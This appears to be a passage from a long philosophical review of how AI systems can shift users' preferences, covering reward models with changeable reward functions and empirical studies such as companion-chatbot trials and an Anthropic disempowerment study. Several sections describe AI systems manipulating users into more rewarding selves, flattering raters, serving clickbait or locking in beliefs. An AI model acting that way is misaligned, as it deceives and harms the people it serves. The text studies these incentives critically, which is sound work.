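A series of approved steps can't lead a person back to where she started if people get the most satisfaction from any way of living once they are used to it, and if we can compare satisfaction over time. Each approved step raises her satisfaction, and getting used to the result raises it further or leaves it unchanged. The change-loving trader whom Elster borrowed from von Weizsäcker has the opposite bias, since he would gladly reverse his first trade once he had made it.

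Without the further assumptions, the bias alone does not rule out circles. Von Weizsäcker gives an example with three options, and the rankings from best to worst are:

- when used to A: B, A, C
- when used to B: C, B, A
- when used to C: A, C, B

Each comparison between two options fits his definition, yet this person would happily go from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. To exclude such cases, he assumes among other things that preferences vary continuously and that people always want more.

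Even without circles, the end point may not be good. Suppose that in the 30-step example each step away from friends also makes the woman's evenings slightly easier, by an amount worth 0.0005. This outweighs the 0.0004 she loses by taking the step, so she approves. Once her ideal has caught up, she would lose both 0.0004 and the extra ease by going back, so she refuses. Her preferences are adaptive in von Weizsäcker's sense, and she never returns to an earlier step. By the end she has gained 0.015 in ease, but her first self still judges the end point to be a loss of 0.345 overall.

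If we let only the last self judge the later life, as Bykvist's method suggests, drifting is better by 0.015. If we use a weighted sum of the first and last selves, staying is better unless the first self has less than about 4% of the weight. The absence of circles gives us no reason to prefer either answer.

Von Weizsäcker proves that, when approved steps never circle and choices settle in the way described, we can give every option a score that shows which options a person could reach from which others. The score reflects only what she could reach by steps she approves, not how good the options are for her. In the example, it rises as she sees less of her friends, because ease is the only thing that favours every step. She would have no reason to stop at 0.20, and ten more steps would leave her with no time for friends. If evenings with friends were easier by the same small amount, she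 would instead approve every step from 0.20 up to 0.80. A company that can make one kind of evening slightly more convenient can therefore choose the direction in which she changes.

Von Weizsäcker can treat such a chain as progress only by assuming what he calls the Improvement Axiom. It states that people prefer a series of improvements to staying where they are, even when they know their preferences will change along the way. He thinks everyday life supports this, and he is probably right about rising incomes. But the woman in the companion case would have deleted the app if she had seen where her evenings were leading. He also recognises that a person's starting point may affect where her choices settle, and that she may end up with something better than the nearby alternatives but not the best she could have had. This could be true of the woman if one quiet evening with the companion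 is better for her than one awkward dinner, while a year of dinners would have given her friends.

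## What an AI system would do if it served each self

If users' preferences can change, engineers who train an AI companion have to decide which self it should satisfy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, work out what a system would do under eight different answers. They begin with Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore all that and order fast food. It is unclear which request the assistant should follow. A system trained to maximise her future satisfaction might avoid the conflict by soothing her worries about her health, because this could leave her more satisfied than encouraging her to eat well, even though she would then eat badly.

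### A reward function that can change

Their model extends the Markov decision process, a standard way to describe an AI system that makes one decision after another. It has four parts:

- states, which describe the situation at each step
- actions that the system can take
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state after each action
- a reward function, which scores each step

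A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total score over a given number of steps, called the horizon. The reward function, which assigns the scores, normally stays fixed. That makes sense for a game like chess, where the moves don't change what counts as winning.

Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change with the person's cognitive state, written θ, which covers anything that affects how she rates things, including her preferences, beliefs and moods. The system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. The person in one cognitive state can also rate steps that she would live through in another. In the companion case, the woman who has just arrived in the city can rate an evening two years later, when she will feel differently about it.

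A situation is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every version of the person that could come about. If one policy is best according to all of them, nobody needs to decide which version should judge.

### Bob and Diana

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his original state. The original Bob rates each showing at −100, even for times when he would be a believer. The converted Bob rates each showing at +100, even for times when he would have stopped believing. Suppose that doing nothing is worth 10 a step to the original Bob. If each step counts as Bob rates it at the time, the totals are:

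| Steps | Always show | Never show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |

From the third step onwards, converting Bob pays off.

Most people would distrust the converted Bob's ratings. But Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same mathematical structure. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She doesn't want the nudge, but after exercising she is glad of it and wants the trainer to keep nudging her, including when she is tired again. Many people would trust the energised Diana over the tired one.

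A rule based only on the rewards has to treat Bob and Diana alike, so if they deserve different treatment, it will be wrong about one of them. The same is true of the woman with the companion and the man in the music case, whose earlier and later selves disagree in the same pattern.

One could reply that the model leaves out whatever makes the cases different, such as the fact that the conspiracy theories are false. That seems right, but somebody would have to identify every relevant fact and add it to the model. Carroll and colleagues think this would be very hard in practice, especially for a system that people use for many purposes.

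### Eight rules

The table shows what each rule leads a system to do, assuming that Bob starts out in his original state unless it says otherwise.

| Rule | Whose ratings count | What the system does | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | The first self's, throughout | Leaves Bob alone, but keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one | Locks people in, and may still change them |
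| Real-time reward | Each self's, for the steps it lives through | Converts Bob if there are at least three steps | Rewards changing people into selves who give higher ratings |
| Final reward | The last self's, for the whole period | Converts Bob even if there is only one step | Ignores what earlier selves wanted |
| Privileged reward | Those of one self the designers choose | Depends on their choice | Designers may choose the wrong self |
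| Natural shifts reward | Those of the selves the person would have had without the system | Leaves Bob alone, but pushes a would-be poet into a life he will dislike | Can't aim for better preferences than the person would have had anyway |
| Constrained real-time reward | Each self's, but the system may not alter how preferences develop | Leaves Bob alone | Rules out helpful changes, such as those from teaching |
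| Myopic reward | The present self's, for the next step only | Leaves Bob alone, but serves clickbait | Overlooks later harms and benefits |
| ParetoUD | Every possible self's, compared with inaction | Leaves Bob alone | Often permits only inaction |

These examples show that each rule can fail, but not how often it would fail with real users. Carroll and colleagues say that researchers still need to study this with human data.

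### Serving the first self

A system that serves only the first self may have a reason to prevent or reverse changes in a person's preferences, even though it gains nothing from a later self's approval. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist and later loses interest by chance, the system will try to convert him back, because his first self wanted conspiracy theories.

Carroll and colleagues also describe a video game in which a person and a robot cook together. At first, the player cares only about the score and delivering plates, but he would enjoy handling onions more after trying it. A robot that serves the player's first self would stop him from ever putting an onion in a pot, even when adding one would help them score. Similarly, if a friend got the man in the music case interested in string quartets, his tutor would try to get him to prefer his old songs again.

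This is lock-in, and asking people again later what they want may not end it. A conspiracy theorist whom the system has kept believing in conspiracies will say he wants more of them. The same could happen in therapy. Suppose developers learn what a user named Charlie wants, then train a therapy chatbot to maximise it over many conversations. If he approved of unhealthy thought patterns at the start, the chatbot may encourage them even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

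Serving the first self can also turn a person into someone the first self never wanted to be. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he won't pursue it without encouragement. Once he lives as a poet, he dislikes it and rates each step at −10. A system that serves Derek's first self will encourage him to become a poet and keep him at it, however much he comes to hate it.

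### Serving each self in turn

Real-time reward avoids this problem because Derek's unhappiness counts while he feels it. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems already follow something like this rule when developers train them to maximise clicks over time, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

But a system can then raise its total by turning the person into a self who gives higher ratings. In another of their examples, the first self rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Influence produces a second self, who rates being left alone at 25 and being influenced at 20. Both selves would rather be left alone. Yet over three steps, leaving the person alone gives a total of 15, while influencing her twice and then leaving her alone gives 0 + 20 + 25 = 45.

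A defender of real-time reward could say that the person is happier as her second self. This assumes that both selves rate on the same scale, which was also a problem in Pettigrew's case of the happy parent. If the second self is only a more generous rater, her higher ratings don't show that she is happier. Carroll and colleagues would respect what both selves want, which seems right when the selves agree.

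Perhaps Bob should have rated years as a conspiracy theorist lower than −100 if he really objected to them. But if the original Bob may adjust his ratings to get the result he wants, the converted Bob may too, and neither would have a reason to stop.

Carroll and colleagues also prove a theorem for simple cases in which a person has two possible reward functions, chance plays no part, and one action switches her permanently from the first to the second. If the best long-run average reward after the switch is higher than the best she could have without it, then over a long enough horizon, every policy that maximises real-time reward will make the switch.

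This is because the system loses points only once, when it switches her, but gains points at every later step. If the switch loses 1,000 points and then earns 2 extra points a day, the gains make up for the loss after 500 days. An AI companion that someone uses for two years could therefore gain from a change that would not be worth making if they used it for only a month.

Shorter horizons remove some incentives of this kind but create others. A system that looks only one step ahead will serve clickbait, because readers click now and become disillusioned later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this. It can be hard to tell how far ahead a system is effectively planning. A recommender may choose only the next video but base that choice on predicted watch time for the whole session. If engineers keep retraining it on the results, it could come to behave as if it planned the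 whole session.

### Serving the last self

Under final reward, the last self rates everything that happened. The system can convert Bob in a single step, and he will approve of the change. With Derek, the system gets the most reward by keeping him at his poetry until the last step and then withdrawing its encouragement. His old ambition returns, and the ambitious Derek approves of all the time he spent as an unhappy poet.

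Carroll and colleagues compare this rule to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots. People compare a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer. Because they judge after reading, training can reward flattery or hidden mistakes as well as real help. The comparison is loose, since the people who rate answers are often not the users, and one answer changes a person much less than two years of conversation. The problem would be more serious if a company asked long-term users to rate their satisfaction and trained its companion to raise those ratings.

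### Serving one chosen self

Designers could instead choose a self they trust and have the system serve that one throughout. Carroll and colleagues count Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition as a rule of this kind. They don't object to such a rule if the designers choose well.

Designers would have to trust the original Bob but the changed Diana to match the judgments many people would make. A general rule to trust the earlier self, or to trust the later self, would match those judgments in only one of the two cases. A system for the general public would also influence people's hobbies, travel and politics, where it is much less clear which self to trust.

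The example of Derek also counts against this rule. Even if the ambitious Derek is the right judge, satisfying his preferences produces a man who hates his life. An adviser like Railton's might avoid this by considering what being a poet would do to Derek, but designers would then need to know what the adviser would say.

### Giving every self a veto

Carroll and colleagues propose a more cautious rule called ParetoUD. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, meaning that every possible self rates the policy at least as highly as inaction. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that no alternative could improve on for one self without being worse for another.

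The rule can permit real help. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Each future self would prefer its own career, but both agree with the undecided Taylor that staying stuck is worst. The system may therefore encourage either career.

But the rule permits only inaction for Bob, Diana and Derek. It would also prevent the man's tutor from teaching him to love quartets, since his first self would object. Kanwal and Tran argue that the rule would probably lead to inaction in many real cases, and that designers need a further way to judge preference changes.

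The veto also becomes more restrictive as systems become more powerful, because every self that some policy could produce has one, including selves that nobody would want to become. If a system could turn a user into a fanatic, the fanatic could veto the system's actions even if the system never used that power. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when no helpful action passes, designers should ask whether to build the system at all. That is reasonable for Bob's recommender, but less so for a tutor whose student has asked to learn.

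### What would have happened otherwise

The model assumes that the system knows all the reward functions and how its actions change them. In practice, engineers would have to learn this from people's behaviour and feedback, and could easily mistake a change of mood or belief for a change of preference. Carroll and colleagues reply that the assumption strengthens their conclusion, because choosing which self should judge remains difficult even with perfect knowledge.

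The assumption about inaction is more troublesome. The paper defines influence as the difference between how a person's preferences develop with the system and how they would have developed if the system had done nothing. Both the veto and the rules that refer to a natural course depend on this baseline. But a recommender has to show something, so it's unclear what doing nothing would mean. In the clickbait example, the paper treats serving ordinary news as inaction and acknowledges that this is somewhat arbitrary.

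For the woman with the companion, doing nothing could mean that she had no app or one that gave dull answers. Without an app, she might have gone to more dinners or watched television alone. If most people in her city had companions too, her colleagues might have stopped arranging dinners, and taking away only her app would not show how companions had affected her life.

Kanwal and Tran let the baseline vary with the system's purpose, and for an educational system they suggest comparing it with a human tutor. By that standard, the AI tutor may hardly have influenced the man, because a human teacher might also have brought him to love quartets, but compared with having no lessons, it changed him a great deal. Choosing the baseline therefore already involves judging what sort of change is acceptable. Kanwal and Tran also warn that a baseline without intervention is a poor guide when someone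 is already heading towards addiction or violence.

### Limits on influence

Once designers have chosen a baseline, Kanwal and Tran would limit how far a system may move a person's preferences from it. They propose one limit for each step and another for the total over the whole period. The limit on the total is meant to catch slow drift, which a limit on single steps would miss.

In the chain of thirty monthly steps, the woman's ideal share of free time with friends fell by 0.02 a month, from 0.80 to 0.20. Suppose the baseline is 0.80, where her ideal would have stayed without the companion. Kanwal and Tran describe their first limit as a limit on speed, but their formula measures the distance from the baseline at each moment. If that distance may not exceed 0.10, her ideal would reach 0.70 in the fifth month and stop falling. The same limit would also allow the whole drop of 0.10 to happen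 in one day.

The total adds up the distances for every month. By the fifth month it is 0.30, and if her ideal then stays at 0.70, it grows by 0.10 a month. It reaches a limit of 3 in month 32, although her ideal hasn't changed since month five. Even a small, welcome change would eventually exceed a fixed limit if it lasted long enough. Designers could raise the limit for longer periods, but they would have to decide how much lasting change is acceptable.

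The formula also compares average preferences. If a system were equally likely to make someone love company or hate it, the average might not change. Carroll and colleagues' definition would still count this as influence, because it compares the probabilities of the different ways the person's preferences could develop.

These limits are useful for holding back change, particularly when nobody yet knows whether the change is good. But they don't distinguish the music lessons from the companion, since both changed a person a great deal. Kanwal and Tran therefore add other requirements, among them that a system should not make the factual beliefs behind someone's preferences less accurate and should keep her options open when it is uncertain what she wants.

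### An advisor that asks for reasons

The system could also discuss the change with the user. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, imagines a personal AI advisor that models both who the user is and who she wants to be, then gives advice that brings the two closer. But who she wants to be can change. The advisor could then hold her to the values she started with ("drop anchor") or accept every revision ("chase the horizon"), a choice Lang calls the Anchoring Problem.

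Suppose the advisor reminds a lapsed vegetarian of his ideals, and he says they aren't his. The advisor may have misunderstood him, he may have changed his mind, or he may be making excuses because he wants the meat. Lang suggests that "I never believed that" points to a misunderstanding and "I no longer believe that" to a change. Feeling that he has betrayed himself would be some evidence of weakness, and feeling estranged from the old ideal some evidence of a real change.

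Lang argues that the advisor and the user should reason together and explain themselves to each other, rather than the advisor holding the user to his old values or simply deferring to him. The user has to prove only that his values have changed, not that eating meat is right. The advisor should ask for more justification if the change is abrupt, large and poorly explained, and should leave its models as they are while the evidence is unclear.

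This is a sensible way to handle sudden reversals, but it could miss gradual change. The woman changed by small steps, and each month she had an ordinary explanation, such as a tiring week. An advisor that accepted each revision would end up with a model of someone who had never much wanted friends. It would need to keep its first model and sometimes ask her about how much she had changed overall. Lang expects the advisor to compare her behaviour across time, so the proposal could accommodate this.

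The conversation itself may change what she values. Lang recognises that people can give machines too much authority, even about their own values, and that a false claim about what someone wants can come true once she believes it. The risk is higher for people who, like this woman, are isolated and consult the advisor constantly. Lang would have the advisor influence users as little as possible unless they choose otherwise, and points out that advertisers, friends and family already influence them. But an advisor that also judges whether her values have really changed has an unusual kind of power over her. It would be safer if the company that profits from how she spends her evenings did not run the advisor.

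### Aiming at good assistance

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should meet standards suited to its role, rather than target any self's preferences, and that the people it affects should agree on those standards. For a general assistant, the standard is what a good assistant would do. Such an assistant admits uncertainty about what the user wants, helps her make hard choices without pretending to know the best answer, and lets her values change in acceptable ways without manipulating her. It also respects other people's interests. It uses her preferences as information about how to help her but doesn't try to maximise them.

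Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think current training already works partly like this. People who compare a chatbot's answers often judge whether they are helpful, harmless and truthful, rather than saying what they would personally like. On this interpretation, reinforcement learning from human feedback teaches a model a standard of conduct, although developers usually describe it as learning preferences. This doesn't remove the incentive to flatter, because an answer can look helpful to the rater without being helpful.

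Roles can explain differences that the reward numbers don't capture. A trainer's job includes getting tired people to exercise, and a music teacher's job includes introducing students to music they don't yet like. Converting people to conspiracy theories is not part of a recommender's job. The woman wanted the companion as a stopgap, and a good stopgap would not make her less interested in finding friends.

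But the role of a companion is less settled than that of a teacher. The company may advertise it as a partner for life, and after two years the woman may want that. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people affected negotiate what a good companion should do, but those people may include users whose ideas of a good companion have already drifted. The standard also depends on a distinction between acceptable and unacceptable ways of changing someone's values, but doesn't provide one.

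## What people say before and after their preferences change

To serve any of these selves, a company would first have to find out what that self wants, usually by asking the user or watching what she does. Psychologists and economists have studied how far we can trust people's reports of their past, present and future wants. Most of these studies don't involve AI, but their participants faced much the same task as the woman in the companion case, who would have had to predict her new life at the start and would now have to remember her old one.

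### Predicting one's own changes

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, argue that people of all ages underestimate how much they will change. They surveyed more than 19,000 adults, most of them recruited through the website of a popular television show. Some participants described what they had been like ten years earlier, and others predicted what they would be like in ten years. The researchers compared each age group's predictions with the memories of people ten years older. For example, they compared how much 30-year-olds expected to change by 40 with how much 40-year-olds thought they had changed since 30. The older groups consistently reported more change in personality, values and preferences than the younger groups expected.

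In the part on preferences, 7,130 people named their favourite music, food, hobby and type of holiday, and their best friend. They then said whether each had been different ten years ago, or would be different ten years from now. In an experiment with 170 people, one group would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time. The other group would pay an average of $80 to see a concert that week by the band they had loved ten years before.

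Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objects that the researchers never followed anyone over time, so people may have exaggerated how much they had changed in the past. He also thinks the concert comparison is unfair, because fans of an old favourite may have heard its disappointing later albums. Quoidbach and colleagues had partly anticipated the first objection by comparing their results with a separate survey that had tested the personalities of 3,808 Americans twice, about ten years apart. The similarity between the two tests was 0.52, where 1 would mean no change. In their own study, the similarity was 0.51 between people's current and remembered personalities, and 0.65 between their current and predicted ones. This suggests that people's predictions were wrong rather than their memories, although the two surveys used different personality questionnaires.

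The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg made a different objection, which Berreby reports. Someone can expect to change and still be right to predict no change in each particular preference. Suppose each of five preferences has a 40% chance of changing within ten years. The best guess for each is that it will stay the same, but on average two will change, and the chance that none will is only 0.6⁵, or about 8%. A gap between predictions and memories could therefore appear in the study of favourite music and food without any bias. The objection doesn't apply when people estimate how much they will change overall. Quoidbach and colleagues asked 1,163 people for such an estimate and found the same gap, though they again had to rely on people's memories.

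Results from a survey that followed the same people over time are more mixed. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, used data on 2,390 Americans who had rated their lives from 0 to 10 three times, about nine years apart. At the second interview, participants also predicted their rating in ten years. About 38% predicted the right amount of change, 26% too much and 36% too little. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, analysed the same survey and found that the average size of people's changes was larger than they had predicted. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, confirmed this for their own sample, with an average change of 0.97 points against a predicted 0.82, but pointed out that people under 60 had mostly expected more improvement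 than they got.

Both sides can be right, because one measures how far people move and the other also considers the direction. Even the difference in size between predicted and measured changes may be partly an artefact. Someone who rates her life 8 on a good day and 7 on a bad day nine years later is counted as having changed, but a prediction made in the same interview as the first rating does not include this day-to-day variation. Life satisfaction is also not a preference, and people may find it easier to imagine being happier than to imagine wanting something else.

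More recent research suggests that people underestimate personality change in general. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026), 887 Americans estimated how much various characteristics change between the ages of 15 and 90. They thought personality changed less than almost any other characteristic. The researchers then analysed eight long-running surveys of 166,971 people in four countries, and found that average personality changed about as much as income, self-esteem or life satisfaction, and often more. The participants were judging people in general, so they may have been better at judging themselves, but it would be surprising if they were much better.

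People therefore probably underestimate somewhat how much their values and tastes will change. An earlier self who predicts her preferences poorly can still be a good judge of what is worth wanting. The woman could have been right that she should always prefer friends, even if she was wrong that she would. But someone who expects to stay the same has little reason to set herself a limit or take much notice of a warning that her preferences may drift.

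### Answers that vary within two weeks

People can also give different answers when nobody has tried to influence them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to choose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in things like how many years of life a transplant would give them, how many dependent children they had and how long they had waited.

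Each session had 60 such choices, and six of them came up twice in every session. The sessions were at most three days apart, and the results cover the 404 people who completed at least three sessions.

In a study by Keswani and colleagues, people changed their answer to a repeated choice between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the choice. They changed their answers more often when the choice was hard and when they took more considerations into account. Some came to rely more on the consideration they cared about most. This could mean that they had worked out what mattered to them, or that they were tired and wanted to finish. The researchers could not tell which, because they had not recorded people's reasons.

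No AI system tried to influence anyone in this study, which makes it useful as a comparison. If a user's answers to a few hard questions differ after a month with a chatbot, we can't call the difference drift until we know how often people's answers differ anyway. Trials can account for this with a control group, as Shi and colleagues did, but a company looking at one user's record has none. It would need to ask her the same questions several times before she started using the chatbot and several times later. Even then, it could detect only that her answers had shifted and would have to ask her why.

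### Patients who have lived both lives

The best reason to trust the later self's judgment is that it has lived with both the old values and the new ones. A survey by Smith and colleagues, reported in *Misremembering colostomies?* (2006), casts doubt on that reason. A colostomy is a surgical opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties into a bag. The researchers questioned 195 patients by post, 100 of whom had since had the operation reversed, and 567 members of the public online. They measured how bad people thought life with a colostomy was by asking how much of their lifespan they would give up to avoid it. Someone who would accept eight years in normal health instead of ten with a colostomy rates life with a colostomy at 0.8, where normal health is 1.

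People whose colostomies had been reversed valued life with a colostomy much lower than current patients did, and about the same as the public did. *Systematic review of health state utility values for economic evaluation* puts the difference between former and current patients at 0.20. Out of a ten-year lifespan, former patients would give up two more years than current patients would to live without a colostomy.

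All the patients had lived both with and without a colostomy, but the two groups' answers differed depending on whether they had one when the researchers asked. Experience of both lives therefore doesn't seem to be enough to make someone a reliable judge. Smith and colleagues suggest that the former patients didn't remember their experience accurately, and worked out what it must have been like from a general idea of how a colostomy affects people.

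The disagreement could have other explanations, since the two groups were different people. Patients who had their colostomies reversed may have disliked them more to begin with. They may also have had less reason to get used to them, because they had them for less time or always knew they were temporary. The disagreement also doesn't show that current patients are right. A defender of Sen could compare them to the contented widows in the Singur survey, while Barnes would object to discounting their answers just because they have adapted.

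Better evidence about memory comes from asking the same people twice. *Breast cancer survivors' recollection of their quality of life* compares what women reported at the start of a trial with what they later remembered about that time. They remembered being worse off than they had reported on seven of ten scales, and significantly better off on none. On average, they had rated their body image at 83 out of 100 but remembered it as 67. The comparisons involve only about 120 to 130 women, but differences between groups can't explain the result.

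Ratings can also change when the thing being rated stays the same. *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* reports that 44 people with spinal cord injuries expected their health rating to rise by 0.16 between the first and third interviews, but it rose by only 0.06. They may have recovered less than they hoped or come to expect more of good health. The same ambiguity affects Pettigrew's sums, which require an earlier and a later self to use the same scale.

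This is a reason for the woman with the companion to distrust her memories of dinners with friends. She now thinks of company as tiring, and may remember the dinners as more tiring than they were. If she went back to her friends for good, she might remember her evenings with the companion as lonelier than they were. Notes written at the time would be better evidence than either memory.

### Four weeks without Facebook

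People's approval of a product should be more informative after they have spent time away from it. Economists tested something close to this before AI companions were common. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues recruited 2,743 American Facebook users. Some were willing to deactivate their accounts for $102 or less, and the researchers paid a random selection of them to do so for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections.

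Deactivating Facebook for four weeks freed about an hour a day. People spent more time with friends and family, and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news, and their well-being improved slightly, by about 0.09 of a standard deviation. Afterward, they used Facebook on their phones about a fifth less than the control group did, and would accept less money to give it up again.

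Some participants had probably learned that they missed Facebook less than they expected. But they could also have lost a habit or got used to life without it, in which case the four weeks had shaped their new opinion as much as years on Facebook had shaped their old one. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but it does show that how much people value a product while using it can be a poor guide to how much they will value it after a break. The break's effect was limited, though, since most people went back.

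A larger experiment before the 2020 election found even smaller effects on mood. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott and colleagues report that six weeks without Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and six weeks without Instagram improved it by 0.041. The comparison groups had deactivated for one week, so the figures may leave out any gains from that week.

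A similar experiment with AI companions might find larger effects in either direction, because a companion can take the place of other people, while Facebook in 2018 connected people with one another. The experiment would also have to include people who would refuse $102 to stop using their companion, because Allcott and colleagues excluded the most attached users, whose approval is hardest to interpret.

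### Wanting an AI more and liking it less

Psychologists distinguish "wanting" something from "liking" it, since a smoker may crave cigarettes long after he has stopped enjoying them. Kirk and colleagues designed their month-long trial partly to see whether the two separate when people talk with an AI every weekday. The versions that acted eager for a relationship became less appealing over the month. Meanwhile, the sadness participants reported when their conversations ended rose by about two points a week on a 100-point scale, and slightly faster with the more eager versions. Participants also felt less understood as the weeks went by.

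At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of a separate group who had talked with it only once, a month earlier. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two groups, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Sadness at parting is an imperfect measure of wanting. People can be sad at the end of a holiday without craving another, and most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of individuals came to want the AI more while liking it less. Some people would have shown this pattern by chance, since everyone's ratings go up and down, so the comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people who talked with an eager version instead of a distant one, about one more person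 showed the pattern. When the conversations were also about emotional matters, it was one more for every 11.

If liking and wanting can differ, it matters which of them we ask about. A company that counts how often the woman opens the app measures something closer to wanting. If she told us that she opened it every evening but enjoyed it less each month, she would have a reason to cut down by her own present standards, and nobody would have to decide whether her earlier or later self should judge. If she still enjoyed it as much as ever, the disagreement between the two selves would remain.

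The trial also found that after a month, participants who used the eager versions were about five points more inclined to believe that AI systems really are conscious than those who used the distant versions. A single conversation had no such effect. Some of the apparent new preference for an AI's company may therefore rest on a new belief about what the AI is. If the woman prefers the companion because she thinks it feels affection for her, her preference is derived from that belief, and she might give it up if she came to think otherwise.

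### What users of Claude said at the time and afterwards

A company can also learn what users think of a conversation from their ratings. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 between members of the public and Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. They call a conversation disempowering if it leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really her own, or act against her values. A person's values are seldom clear from a transcript, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, using another Claude model to classify the conversations. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's view of reality, occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations.

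The researchers examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment were rated above average, but ratings were below average where users seemed to have acted against their own values. Some people regretted sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had written, and one typical comment was "it wasn't me".

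The evidence for a contrast between approval at the time and regret afterwards is weaker than it looks. The researchers often identified such cases by the user's expressions of regret, so the low ratings aren't surprising. Anyone who sent a message and was pleased with the result would not have counted. The study also compares different conversations rather than following the same users over time. Anthropic adds that people who leave ratings may not be typical and probably rate the best and worst conversations more often than the rest.

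A more useful result for judging the later self is that ratings stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them. In the main sample, some of these users had come to believe in elaborate conspiracies, and had ended relationships or confronted people because of them. Most still expressed these beliefs and voiced no regret. The circularity objection applies to these users, who approved because they still believed what the conversation had led them to believe.

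How easily a person notices a mistake also depends on what sort of mistake it is. Someone who sends a message in words she would never use can quickly find out that it was a mistake, because her partner replies and she can still judge the message by her old standards. Someone whose beliefs have changed may no longer have any reason to suspect that something is wrong. Gradual changes in values are probably more like the second case, so a lack of complaints from long-term users would not be very reassuring.

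### Good changes and the "true self"

We could instead ask whether a change brought out who the person really is. People often say that someone has "found himself" or "isn't herself any more". In *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe had participants read about people's behaviour and judge whether it reflected their true selves. Participants were more likely to see the true self in behaviour they considered morally good than in behaviour they considered bad. On this pattern, observers would tend to say that a father who becomes devoted to his children has revealed his true self, and that one who becomes neglectful has lost touch with his.

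In a second experiment, observers' answers depended on their own moral values, so people who disagreed about what was good also disagreed about who someone really was. In a third, observers showed the same tendency whether the behaviour came from the person's beliefs or feelings. They were therefore not just applying a theory that the true self lies in feelings rather than beliefs.

The experiments don't show that the observers were wrong. Perhaps people are good deep down, and a change for the better expresses something that was always there. But if observers decide what is authentic partly by deciding what is good, their judgment of authenticity isn't separate evidence that the change was good. An old friend who thinks AI companions are sad may tell the woman that she isn't herself, while another user of the app may tell her that she has finally stopped pretending to enjoy parties, even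 if the two agree about everything that happened to her in the past two years.

People may judge their own changes in the same way. Wright and colleagues suggest that someone who improves may think she has uncovered the person she could always have been, rather than changed. If so, the man in the music case might sincerely say he had always loved string quartets without knowing it. His earlier self would have found this absurd, and the later self's sincerity doesn't settle which of them is right.

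Asking a user whether a change was growth has the same difficulty, because "growth" means a change for the better, and she will normally judge that by the values she has now. Researchers would learn more from narrower questions that she can answer without approving or disapproving of the change. They could ask what she enjoys about her evenings, whether she enjoys them as much as she did six months ago, what she believes the companion feels, and when she last tried a week without it. They would also need her answers from before she installed the app, because she may misremember what she would have said then.

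## Telling harm from growth

Arguments about whether a change was harm or growth often run together three claims:

- The change left the person worse off.
- The influence that caused it was wrong.
- The new preference now deserves satisfaction, so other people have a reason to help with it or at least not to stand in its way.

### Three separate claims

Each claim can be true while the other two are false. Suppose a man asks an AI tutor to teach him poker. It teaches him well and warns him honestly about the odds, but he comes to love playing for money and loses his savings. He is worse off, but the tutor did nothing wrong, and his friends have no reason to lend him money for another game.

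Suppose a chatbot lies to a man until he wants the council to evict his neighbour. The lying is wrong even if his life goes as well as before, and nobody should help him get the neighbour evicted. In the music case, only the third claim is true. The man is no worse off and his tutor treated him properly, but a friend choosing his birthday present has a reason to buy string quartets.

The claims can also be true together. In Pettigrew's adoption example, the government wronged the man by blackmailing him into becoming a father, but it would wrong him again by taking the child away because its methods had been improper. Terlazzo's stonemason is worse off than she would have been as a lawyer, but her trade still deserves support.

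Keeping the claims apart helps with a recent dispute. In *Inauthentic Value Shifts*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2026) defend their concern that talking with AI systems can change people's values without their noticing and alienate them from their own identity. Their critic, Aboodi, thinks such changes may be a problem, but only when manipulation causes them. Aboodi may be right that without manipulation nobody has wronged the user, but the user may still be worse off, because feeling estranged from one's own values is unpleasant whatever caused it. This doesn't settle the companion case, because the woman feels no estrangement.

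Aboodi also argues that the worry about authenticity and autonomy is peculiar to Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Buijsman and colleagues are especially concerned about users outside these societies, because language models tend to reflect the values of people within them. But someone who cares little about individual autonomy could still object if an assistant gradually made her care less about her duties to her parents.

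### What to compare the changed life with

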